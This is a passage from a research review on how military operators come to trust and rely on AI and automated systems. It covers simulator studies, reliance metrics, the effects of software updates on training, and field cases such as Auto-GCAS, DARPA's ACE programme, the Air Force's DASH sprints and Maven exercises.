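Mezzacappa and colleagues found a problem with their questionnaire. Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike, produced four groups. Three were fairly easy to interpret: whether the device follows the plan and works, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive statements about trust that ran in the opposite direction to the others. The researchers concluded that this version may not clearly measure trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked about two things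 at once. The data came from events with only 67 soldiers, a small number for this kind of analysis. Still, questions can evidently look relevant but measure something else, even when experienced soldiers help write them.

### Army aviators in a simulator

The most direct military test comes from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, recruited 17 Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes, in which they monitored systems, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources at the same time.

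The aviators could switch on automation for any task at any time, which the researchers called delegation. The simulator also prompted them to switch it on when performance on a task dropped too low, and following the prompt counted as compliance. Reliance was the share of time the automation was running. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two. The aviators completed a propensity-to-trust questionnaire before the trials and Jian's checklist after each one.

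Aviators who were generally more trusting also gave the automation higher trust ratings, but neither questionnaire predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. The task mattered much more. Aviators switched on automation without a prompt in 59 of 68 trials for resource management and 51 of 68 for tracking, compared with 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high.

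Participants used the automation about as much when it was 70 percent reliable as when it was 90 percent. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels seemed good enough to people with four tasks to manage. That judgement may have been sensible, since scores rose by about one point for each 10 percent increase in automation use. Five minutes may also have been too short for participants to notice the difference.

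The researchers see a gap between belief and behaviour, but the study was too small to show that trust has no effect. If each aviator provided one trust score and one reliance score, the correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. Repeated trials help somewhat, but the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. Time with the automation running is also a crude measure of reliance, because an aviator who left it on and caught its mistakes would score the same as one who missed them.

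### Trusting people rely only slightly more

Patton pooled studies that correlated people's trust ratings with how much they used automation or agreed with it. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with the highest coming from a study of only six people. The weighted average was 0.15, which means that differences in trust account for about 2 percent of the variation in reliance.

If an instructor picked two trainees at random and predicted that the one with the higher trust score would rely on the system more, a correlation of 0.15 would make the prediction right about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This assumes that both measures follow a normal distribution. Researchers would need about 350 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a weak relationship, about 20 times as many as the aviator study had.

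Trust may be more closely related to how much people check. The average correlation between trust and looking at the automation or its data was −0.31, which suggests that people who trust more monitor less. But this average combines only three correlations, from studies with 35 and six participants. It also leaves out an experiment in which participants had to click to see extra information and the more trusting ones did so more often.

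Self-confidence helps explain why trust predicts reliance so weakly. In Patton's own experiments, which included detecting hostile ships, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. One analyst might rate their trust in a classifier at 7 out of 10 and their confidence in themselves at 9, while another gives ratings of 5 and 3. The second analyst is likely to rely on the classifier more, despite trusting it less.

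Convenience also affects reliance. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because they felt more socially at ease using it. A staff officer who is reluctant to disturb a busy intelligence specialist might likewise rely on AI, even while trusting the specialist more.

These comparisons are between people, but trust can still rise and fall with reliance in one person over time, which may be why Lee and Moray's model could account for most of the variation in operators' reliance. However, Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings increased twice as fast as people's use of it. An instructor who sees a large change in trust after a course should therefore not assume an equally large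 change in behaviour. In the drone-team study by Johnson and colleagues, trust was higher after calibration training, without a clear gain in performance. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, trust in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

### Can one measure stand for both?

Benk and Sokol (2026) object in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts differ. In a typical experiment, researchers vary an AI's reliability and record how often people agree with it. If agreement rises and falls with reliability, they may conclude that trust is calibrated, although participants may have been responding to workload or convenience.

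Benk and Sokol also argue that calibration makes sense only where someone can establish the right answer. Their example is a hiker who asks an AI for the shortest path, receives a correct answer, and is injured because the path offers no shelter from a storm. The hiker's trust was justified, but the shortest path was the wrong thing to ask for. An instructor can score whether a trainee correctly identified a vehicle as a launcher, but would find it much harder to score whether a headquarters should have accepted a recommended plan of attack, because the right choice depends on the commander's aims and on what the enemy would have done otherwise. For such decisions, an evaluator might examine whether the staff considered alternatives and questioned the software's assumptions.

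Some researchers argue that decision theory can provide a rigorous standard for reliance. Benk and Sokol answer that such a standard requires known goals and outcomes, which the harder decisions lack. They do not claim that trust is irrelevant.

Attitudes also help to predict whether people choose to use a system at all. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, discusses a three-item trust scale by McGrath and colleagues. Scores changed with how trustworthy the AI was and predicted people's intention to rely on it. But people reported that intention on a questionnaire too, and the aviators show that behaviour may not match such answers. The case for measuring attitudes is stronger among senior officers like those Lushenko surveyed, who help to decide which systems the military develops and how it introduces them. A console operator ordered to use a system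 has much less choice.

### What to record after a course

An evaluator should start with trainees' decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. They describe a method that records a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer, and compares all three with the truth. The most informative cases are those in which the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. Two rates summarise these cases:

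- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and their first answer was wrong.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their answer when it is right and the AI is wrong.

Suppose trainees judge whether each of 100 vehicles is a launcher. The software classifies 80 of them correctly, and the trainees' first answers are right 70 percent of the time, whether or not the software is right. On average, the software could correct 24 of their mistakes and mislead them in 14 cases where their first answers were right. The table compares two imaginary courses.

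| | Before training | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice, out of 24 | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Kept a correct answer against wrong advice, out of 14 | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Final answer agreed with the software, out of 100 | 87 | 83 | 76 |
| Final answer correct, out of 100 | 81 | 85 | 80 |

Course B looks better to an evaluator who counts only commission errors or agreement with the software. But it made trainees reject so much correct advice that they ended up slightly less accurate than before. Course A taught its trainees to recognise more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the correct advice. A trust questionnaire could show the same fall in trust after both courses.

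Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants to answer before seeing the AI's answer, which can itself reduce over-reliance. To test trainees who will see the software's answer first, an evaluator could measure their unaided accuracy on a separate, equally difficult set of images. Comparing this with their accuracy when the software is right and when it is wrong would show how much the software helps and harms them, but not which of their answers it changed.

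The evaluator should also record which images, sensors and reports trainees open before they decide, including when the software has flagged nothing. Some exercises should stop after the decision, as one of the Berlin experiments did, so that the instructor can ask trainees what the evidence showed. Comparing response times for right and wrong output can also help, because trainees who take equally long over both may be looking at the evidence without noticing when it contradicts the output. A short response time means little without this comparison, since an expert and an inattentive novice can both answer quickly.

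These measures are better for judging courses than individuals. A trainee who keeps 7 of 14 correct answers after receiving wrong advice has a measured rate of 50 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. An evaluator would need many more cases to certify that person, but could assess the course by combining the results of a whole class.

Trust scales can then help explain the results. If trainees accept too much wrong output, their estimates of the software's accuracy in each condition can show whether they misjudge the software or know its faults but do not check its output. If they use the software well in the test but report strong distrust, they may switch it off once they return to their units and nobody requires them to use it.

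## Training for systems that change after the course ends

A good test result after a course applies only to the version of the software that the trainees used. An analyst who has learned that a classifier confuses fuel trucks with launchers will check its launcher labels. If the next version tells the two apart but misses launchers under camouflage nets, the analyst will keep checking labels that are now right and will have no reason to search under the nets. Part of the training is now out of date, even though the analyst remembers all of it and the software may be better on average. The same can happen without an update if the conditions or the incoming data change.

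### Counting the errors that move

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, propose a measure of how far an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

An update that introduces no new errors scores 100 percent. Suppose evaluators run two versions of a classifier on the same 100 images, with these results:

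| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 87 | 3 | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Compatibility is 87 ÷ 90, or 96.7 percent, but three of the new version's six errors are on images that an experienced analyst had learned not to check. If the analyst used to check exactly the ten images that the old version got wrong, and corrected them all, the analyst and software together made no mistakes. If the analyst checks the same ten after the update, the new version already gets seven of them right, and its three new errors get through. The update raises the software's accuracy from 90 to 94 percent but lowers the team's from 100 to 97. An update that reached only 92 percent but made no new errors would have been better for this analyst.

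The same update can affect two operators differently, so Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility with one person's mental model, which counts only the cases where that person trusts the software. If all three new errors occur in fog, an analyst who always checks foggy images will catch them.

### How people cope with an update

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with a game in which paid online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The researchers set the right answers at random, so the workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong (for example, whenever an object was both blue and square). Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers who distrusted the advice could get the right answer another way, but then earned nothing for that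 object.

Marvin was 80 percent accurate at first, and an update halfway through the 150 rounds raised its accuracy to 85 percent. Workers did better after a compatible update, such as one that made Marvin fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. After an incompatible update, they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate version, because they had to relearn where Marvin failed.

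The payments help to explain this. Over the last 75 rounds, a worker who knew exactly when Marvin failed would earn about $2.40 with the old version and $2.55 with the new one. Accepting one unexpected error would cost 16 cents, more than the entire gain from the update. The researchers set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes decisions. With a lower penalty, the same update might have been worthwhile. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that teams eventually return to their earlier performance. However, Marvin's users learned the result of every decision immediately, which few targeting analysts do.

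Bansal and colleagues also retrained real models that predicted reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. The models improved, but their compatibility scores were only 40 to 76 percent. These scores may be unusually low, because few updates to a fielded system would add so much data at once. Developers can raise compatibility by adding a penalty during retraining for errors on cases that the old version got right. In these tests, a light penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, while a heavy one reduced it more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) also describes this trade-off.

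### Whether people notice

Operators who do not know that the software has changed have no reason to relearn it. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify faces in photographs from the American Civil War. Each person made eight searches, and the researchers switched at random between an old and a new face recognition model. After each search, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search.

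Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57 percent of the comparisons where the model had changed and in 62 percent of those where it had not. The difference should have been easy to see, because the old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one 20, and the screen showed the number. But most searches used a different photograph, which gave participants another explanation for different results, and eight searches are too few to get to know a system. Operators in the 18th Airborne, who used Maven's algorithms daily, did notice when the weather made an algorithm perform worse.

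Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the better model barely improved people's results. Participants found 63 percent of the correct matches among the new model's results and 56 percent among the old one's, and made false identifications about equally often. But these figures leave out matches that the models never retrieved. In the researchers' benchmark, the new model retrieved 76 percent of correct matches and the old one 54 percent. Multiplying each model's two rates suggests that participants found roughly 48 percent of all correct matches with the new model and 30 percent with the old. People can evidently benefit from an update without noticing it, at least when it mainly adds correct results.

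Telling users that they have a new model does not ensure that they understand it. Mohanty and colleagues asked ten regular users of a photo identification website to compare the site's old and new models over two weeks, without explaining how they differed. Seven generally preferred the new one. Some users thought it was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought the old one used more of the face. One suspected that the old model was matching soldiers' caps. A targeting cell that is told only that its model has changed could form several incompatible theories about when to trust it.

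Updates that change an AI's explanations can also affect trust for the wrong reasons. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, had online workers judge whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default. Halfway through, the AI's explanations changed by different amounts for different groups, but its recommendations were the same for everyone. Participants noticed the new explanations and followed the advice about as often as before, which was reasonable. In the loan task, though, their stated trust rose or fell depending on how well the new explanations matched common beliefs about loans. An instructor who surveyed trust after such an update might report a change unrelated to the software's accuracy.

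When a system gets worse during use, people may not react. In a small test with 144 recorded steps, Ding and colleagues lowered an AI's performance and found that users mostly did not adjust their trust in response. In one session, the system's trustworthiness score fell from 0.93 to 0.73 while the user's trust stayed at 0.66. At the next step, the user's trust rose to 0.88, although the system had not improved.

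People may need feedback on errors most. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that participants relied heavily on AI advice from the first trial, and concluded that people must see a system's failures before they will rely on it less. When participants were unsure of their answers, even an unhelpful model changed their minds 61 percent of the time. A unit that seldom learns whether the software identified a target correctly could therefore follow a bad new version for a long time.

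### Patriot's new software in 2005 and 2006

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army developed new Patriot software, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), to correct many of the faults blamed for them. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, one unit trained on it to prepare for an official test. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, write that the unit's progress "sounded an alarm bell loudly."

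The unit was completing its training events, but neither individuals nor crews were meeting their performance objectives. Hawley and Mares report that weaknesses they had already found in Patriot training were reappearing, and that neither the course on the new equipment nor the unit's later exercises adequately addressed them. They do not list the tasks that the soldiers failed. The standard certification showed that a crew could fight an air battle in which everything was what it seemed. Soldiers whom Hawley and Mares had interviewed compared this certification to a learner's permit.

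The update gave crews more to learn before the training system's old problems had been fixed. No comparable unit trained on the old version under the same observers, so nobody can tell how much of the shortfall the update caused. Still, the episode shows that a complete training record is poor evidence that a crew has adapted to an update.

Hawley and Mares recommended that crews master ordinary air battles before practising the confusing scenarios that the Defense Science Board had called for. They warned against letting crews treat the surprises in a course as a complete list of what could go wrong. They wanted instructors who had recently done the job well and could explain why each action was right or wrong. They also wanted training to continue until crews could perform, rather than end on a set date, and to teach crew members to coordinate and back each other up. Research on Army aircrews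 suggested that this teamwork training could partly make up for frequent changes in crew members.

Much of this advice is harder to follow when software changes often. Nobody has long experience of a version that came out last week, so even the instructors are partly beginners. Hawley and Mares also cite a rule of thumb that reaching entry-level expertise in a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. On the 18th Airborne's 90-day cycle, an analyst would use about eight versions of Maven in those two years. Knowing what a launcher looks like, or which sensors are independent, should carry over from one version to the next, but knowledge of a particular version's errors might not. The 5,000-hour rule gives no way to count the hours spent learning those errors.

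### Freezing the software or explaining the change

Commanders could forbid updates during an operation so that operators keep working with the version they know. In Bansal and colleagues' game, keeping the old version was better than an incompatible update but worse than a compatible one. Forbidding updates therefore makes most sense when nobody has established where the new version fails.

The objects in that game did not change, but an enemy adapts. In the example of 100 images, the analyst makes no mistakes with the old version and three with the new one. Suppose the enemy introduces a decoy that the old version misidentifies in five images the analyst would not check, and that the new version identifies correctly. The analyst would now make five mistakes with the old version and three with the new one. Freezing the software also leaves known faults in place and does not stop changes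 in the data it uses.

A freeze can at least keep units on the same version. Hatherley points out that if two sites retrain their copies on local data, the copies can give different answers to the same input. An analyst who moves to another headquarters would then be using a different system under the same name.

If the software changes, developers could send operators notes on what is different. Hatherley discusses "update cards" that would list a new version's accuracy, limits and biases. He doubts they would solve what he calls update opacity, which occurs when even experts cannot say why the current version responds to an input differently from the previous one. The cards would describe the model in general, add to users' mental load, and become impractical if updates came every other day. Developers often fail to keep their existing documentation current.

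However, operators may not need to know why the answers changed. Marvin's users learned that it failed on blue squares, but never why. An analyst can't act on the news that accuracy has risen from 90 to 94 percent, but can decide which checks to drop and which to add if developers explain that the software now recognises fuel trucks but misses launchers under nets. Developers can give such guidance only if a person can see what the new errors have in common. If the three new errors look unrelated, developers can honestly advise only more checking everywhere for a while.

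Developers could also explain individual cases, for example by showing why the new version labels a vehicle differently from the old one. Hatherley warns that such explanations would only approximate how the software reached its output and could make users overconfident. He suggests that simpler models that people can understand may often be better, even if they are less accurate, because the goal is for the person and the software to perform well together.

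### When to retrain, and on what

Because people are poor at noticing updates, a measured change in the system would be a better trigger for retraining than an operator's impression. Before each release, evaluators could run both versions on cases with known answers and list those that only the old version got right. The example update would trigger retraining under a rule based on these new errors, but not under one based on average accuracy, which improved. A unit might require practice whenever new errors exceed 1 percent of cases, or whenever the new version labels a civilian vehicle hostile and the old one did not.

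The test set has to be large for such a rule to work. Three new errors in 100 cases are consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 9 percent. Thirty in 1,000 would narrow the range to between 2 and 4 percent. Evaluators also need to know the right answers. Hatherley gives the example of sepsis, for which doctors have no universally agreed test. It can be just as hard to establish whether a building was an enemy headquarters. To catch a decline caused by changing conditions, evaluators would have to repeat the test on recent cases even when nobody had changed the software.

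Instructors could also draw practice material from the list of new errors. Suppose the three new errors in the example are different kinds and each occurs in 1 percent of images. An analyst who practised on 50 random images would have only about a 6 percent chance of seeing all three. An instructor who chose images from the list could show all three in a few minutes, mixed with correct output so that the analyst did not learn to reject everything. The Berlin experiments support this approach, because students who experienced failures were protected mainly against the kinds they had encountered.

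Simulators make such practice possible only if they run the same version as the unit's equipment and draw on similar data. They also need fresh scenarios. Hawley and Mares write that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and play to win. If an instructor reuses last year's exercise on this year's software, the crew may answer from memory without using the software. Hawley and Mares add that a simulator by itself is not training, which requires relevant practice and feedback.

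A recertification test should then measure whether operators catch the new errors and still accept correct output. The PDB-6 unit had completed its events, so it would have met a rule that only required attendance. If a system were updated every 90 days, a day of practice and testing after each release would take about four days a year, which seems manageable. If it changed daily, evaluators would have to decide which changes were large enough to matter, and operators would spend some time using a version that nobody had yet assessed.

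### Humans and machines that learn together

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) proposes a model in which the operator and the software give each other feedback and adapt to each other continuously. The software's authority rises with trust and shared awareness and falls with uncertainty. Maathuis and Cools tried the model in a computer simulation of one hour of planning for a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city that might also disrupt hospitals.

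In the simulation, human expertise and AI competence both grew during the first half hour. Trust then collapsed under high uncertainty, and the software lost its authority. The expected military advantage outweighed the expected civilian harm for only 44 percent of the hour, so the planners would have had to delay, change or abandon the attack. The simulation had no human participants, and its results follow from equations and starting values the researchers chose. They illustrate the proposal but do not show that real planners would learn or trust this way.

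Maathuis and Cools also cite an experiment by van den Bosch and colleagues with human-robot teams in an urban search and rescue task. Structured joint learning helped people understand their robot partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. Wang and Yin cite a study by Honeycutt and colleagues, which found that people who gave feedback to improve a model could come to trust it less.

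Joint learning could also make it harder to hand over a watch. Software that has adapted to one analyst's habits may be unfamiliar to the next, and it may have learned the first analyst's mistakes. A unit would have to decide whose corrections the software should learn from and who checks them.

### Operators as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that soldiers should work with opaque systems the way handlers work with military dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind, but after long familiarity can often sense when the dog is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks this familiarity matters more for trust than transparency does. He notes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about animal behaviour.

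On this view, soldiers who will handle an AI system should begin their training while developers are still training the AI. They would see the data and the early mistakes, and would try to trick or break the system to learn its limits. They would go with it on operations, decide when it was too dangerous to use, and bear responsibility for the results. Afterwards they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

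Wood acknowledges that the comparison fails in several ways. A fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. Software fails for reasons such as bad data or enemy interference rather than fear, so handlers must watch for different signs. Soldiers may also grow too attached to machines that are supposed to be expendable. Wood cites a report of a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

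Updates raise a more serious objection, because a system that developers altered overnight may no longer be the one the handler knew, whereas a dog changes little from one day to the next. Hatherley thinks update opacity is most acute for users who already know a system and are confident in it, because they have firm expectations that an update can violate. Long familiarity could then make a handler slower to doubt the new version. Mohanty and colleagues' participants could not tell when the model had changed, although they had far less experience than Wood's handlers would have.

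Involving handlers in retraining would partly answer this objection, since they could try to break the new version before having to depend on it. This is feasible for a small team with its own robot but much harder for Maven, because few of its many operators could attend a private company's training runs. A unit could instead send a few experienced operators to test each release and teach the others what they found, but most of the unit would then get a briefing rather than the first-hand experience Wood wants.

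Wood describes the proposal as a sketch and leaves its practical details to later work with policymakers and military professionals. Tests on soldiers provide little more support for the other remedies. The main experiments on updates used online workers and users of a photo website, and the PDB-6 train-up involved soldiers but had no comparison group. No published trial appears to have tested whether frozen versions, update notes, retraining triggers or long familiarity help military operators cope with a changed system. Units that receive regular releases could run a simple trial. Before the next release, half of the analysts could practise on errors the new version introduces, while the rest spend the same time on ordinary cases. Evaluators would then count how many wrong outputs each group accepted and how many correct ones it rejected.

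## What exercises and operations show

In exercises and operations, people use a system alongside their other work and under real orders, sometimes for years. Observers can see whether trust grows over that time or whether a unit switches the system off, but explaining why is much harder. Commanders do not assign squadrons to different training courses at random, armed forces and their suppliers choose what to publish, and in a war the right answers may never be known.

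### Fighter pilots and the ground-collision system

The best-documented case is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which is meant to save pilots who have blacked out or lost their bearings. When it detects that an aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes over the controls, levels the wings, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force introduced it in September 2014 after decades of development (Lachance, 2015, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*). Auto-GCAS follows rules that engineers wrote, so it is not a learned system. But pilots can switch it off, so researchers can observe their reliance on it by whether they leave it on.

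Pilots would probably switch off a collision avoidance system that took the controls too early. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the developers of Auto-GCAS dealt with this. They had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. Auto-GCAS acts only after that point. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that point and the last moment at which the hardest pull-up would still clear the ground. If pilots typically pull up two seconds before that last moment, the system has two seconds in which it can act without annoying them.

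The researchers interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots cared most that the system avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because they had seen how reliable it was in tests, and because its pull-up was the one they would have flown themselves. Two arrows on the display, called chevrons, move toward each other as the danger grows, so the pilots could tell when the system was about to act.

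Pilots in ordinary squadrons had not taken part in those tests. Air Force researchers and their colleagues sampled about 500 F-16 pilots from these squadrons in surveys and interviews, carried out in three successive years between 2015 and 2018. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises the results.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
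| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Activation rate | About 10 percent | About 20 percent | About 34 percent |
| Knowledge and training | Little knowledge, much confusion | Pilots practise a recovery that they trigger themselves | The system is part of the pilot curriculum |

Early errors by Auto-GCAS made pilots uncertain about it in the first year. Policies differed between units, and some flew with the system off or turned it off for formation flights. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless concluded from that year's interviews that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. Pilots had a healthy scepticism and tended to blame faults on hardware. Their uncertainty is compatible with appropriate trust, because moderate trust may be about right for a new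 system that still makes mistakes.

Trust then rose mainly because the system saved people. An official U.S. Air Force account, *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, reported that it had saved four pilots since 2014. According to Lyons, the turning point was a video of the system rescuing a student pilot, which became "kind of legendary". Pilots also saw an obvious benefit. In a survey of 142 F-16 pilots, *Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019) found a strong relationship between how useful pilots thought the system was and how much they used it.

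Lyons links the activation rates to pilots' direct experience. If the rates are the share of pilots who had experienced an activation, about two thirds of the pilots in the third year trusted the system without ever having experienced it taking over. Their trust must have come from stories, videos and training. A video of a rescue can show that the system works in some cases, but not how often it fails, and first-hand stories of activations come only from pilots who survived.

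Training may well have helped raise trust. Practising a recovery they triggered themselves let pilots feel the manoeuvre before they needed it. But news of the rescues was spreading at the same time, and engineers were using the researchers' findings to improve the system. By the third year, the engineers were about to fix a type of unwanted activation that had worried pilots in the second. The number of survey responses also fell by almost half, and if sceptics were more likely to stop answering, trust would have appeared to rise. The Air Force could have separated some of these causes by comparing squadrons that introduced the training at different times.

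Orders explain some of the early under-reliance on Auto-GCAS, since a pilot whose unit flew with the system off did not necessarily distrust it. Workload matters less for a pilot than for a targeting analyst, because a pilot who relies on Auto-GCAS has nothing to check or approve.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues had warned that the display's chevrons might encourage pilots to fly closer to the ground, and the first-year interviews suggested that this was possible. By the third year, pilots had begun using the chevrons when strafing (diving to fire at ground targets). This may have made strafing safer by showing pilots how much room they had left, or it may have led them to leave less room. The published summary reports the pilots' trust but not how close to the ground they flew.

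Such high trust would be harder to justify in an image classifier, because an analyst may never find out whether a building was a headquarters, while a pilot usually knows within seconds whether the ground was dangerously close.

### Monitoring an AI pilot in a dogfight

The Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, puts much more demanding software in the cockpit. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes the first flights in which AI algorithms flew an F-16 in close-range combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. Earlier flights against simulated opponents carried a safety pilot who could take over. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in those flights but some differences from the simulations. A pilot who has learned the software's behaviour only in a simulator may therefore have to relearn some of it in the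 air.

The Air Force Test Pilot School funded an experiment to measure pilots' trust during live flight. Nine pilots managed a mission while an autonomous agent flew their aircraft through nine dogfight scenarios. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the agent, how often they looked to see what it was doing, and their mental workload. These measures agreed with the pilots' answers about trust. The researchers had not yet established whether the pilots trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount.

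*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested an aid meant to help pilots divide their attention between the autonomous agent and their other work. With it, pilots did their tasks better, trusted the agent more and had a lower mental workload. The aid did not make the agent fly better, so the extra trust was justified only if the aid helped pilots catch the agent's errors. The aid changed the cockpit rather than the training, although a course could try to teach the same division of attention.

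Few studies observe trust over longer periods. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights from 2021 to 2023 and examined how trust and behaviour varied over time. The review covered normal autonomous flight, so it provides little evidence of how trust would change after a serious failure. Three of the five authors worked for the company Ribbit, and the other two for Canada's defence department and air force.

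The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a pilot in an earlier DARPA test who switched off an AI assistant before it could do anything because he was convinced it would endanger him. Whether this was under-reliance or good judgement depends on whether the assistant was safe.

Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, flew in an AI-controlled F-16 and thought it was already at least as good as the best pilots at the manoeuvres he saw. In Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026), he calls for operators to have plenty of practice, and for simulations that show whether their interventions are necessary. Suppose pilots take over in 30 of 1,000 simulated fights, and replays show that the AI would have coped without them in 24. Instructors would know that most of the interventions were unnecessary, but they would also need to check the other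 970 fights for cases in which a pilot should have taken over.

### The Air Force's battle-management sprints

In April 2025 the Air Force began a series of two-week experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, in Las Vegas. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes how military operators and software developers worked together on tools for fast-moving air battles. In the second sprint, six company teams and one military team watched crews match weapons to targets by hand, then built software to help them. The third, in September 2025, covered whole plans of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft.

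| | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Second sprint: time | About 8 seconds | About 16 minutes |
| Second sprint: options produced | 10 | 3 |
| Third sprint: time | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes |
| Third sprint: workable plans | 97 percent (best tools) | 48 percent |

Major General Robert Claude, the source of the figures for the second sprint, told The War Zone that the software's options were not always workable. For instance, it might recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor on a cloudy day. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more favorable, reporting that the software produced 30 times as many options as human teams, with similar accuracy.

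When software generates more options, people also have more to check. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid. At that rate, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each of the 6,000 would need nearly 17 hours. Crews would have to work from a short list, so the software's ranking would determine which solutions they examined.

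Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports impressive results from the third sprint, but they compare the output of the best software with that of typical people working unaided. Comparing the final decisions of crews with and without the software would be more useful for training. The published accounts do not include figures for how often crews accepted an unworkable plan or rejected a workable one.

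The third sprint also could not show that developers had fixed the weather problem, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Organisers introduced some of its effects by hand, such as a closed airfield. A crew that learned to trust the tools in Las Vegas would still have to find out how the tools performed under cloud.

Henley reports that operators began the third sprint sceptical and came to trust the software. One of them, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of its plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. This attitude is more useful than general confidence because an officer who expects to have to finish a plan has a reason to read it. The operators' trust may have grown because the tools worked, because developers were in the room to explain them, or because people who help to test a tool tend to like it. Nobody appears to have studied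 the operators after they returned to their squadrons.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who managed the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, wanted to keep the uses of AI narrow at first. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argued that operators could then check the AI's answer because they would still have a good idea of what it should look like. The third sprint weakens this argument, because crews whose own plans worked less than half the time might struggle to find the three bad plans in 100 from the best software. But finding the flaw in a plan is often easier than writing a better one, and the Air Force could measure how well crews do this by planting bad plans among the good ones.

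### Maven at African Lion 2026

Exercises with the Maven targeting system are closer to its everyday use. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports from African Lion, an American-led exercise with 30 partner nations in Morocco. Dozens of people at a headquarters in Agadir coordinated movements hundreds of miles away. According to sources familiar with the systems, staff could use Claude to ask questions about Maven's data in plain English.

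Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said that one decision, in which a person approved a target and ordered an artillery unit to strike it, took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. This comparison is one officer's estimate rather than a timed test against a staff without Maven. The effect on scrutiny depends on how staff used to spend the time saved. If they spent it collecting images and telephoning for reports, they could still examine the evidence as carefully as before. If they spent part of it looking for reasons not to fire, the faster process removed some of that scrutiny.

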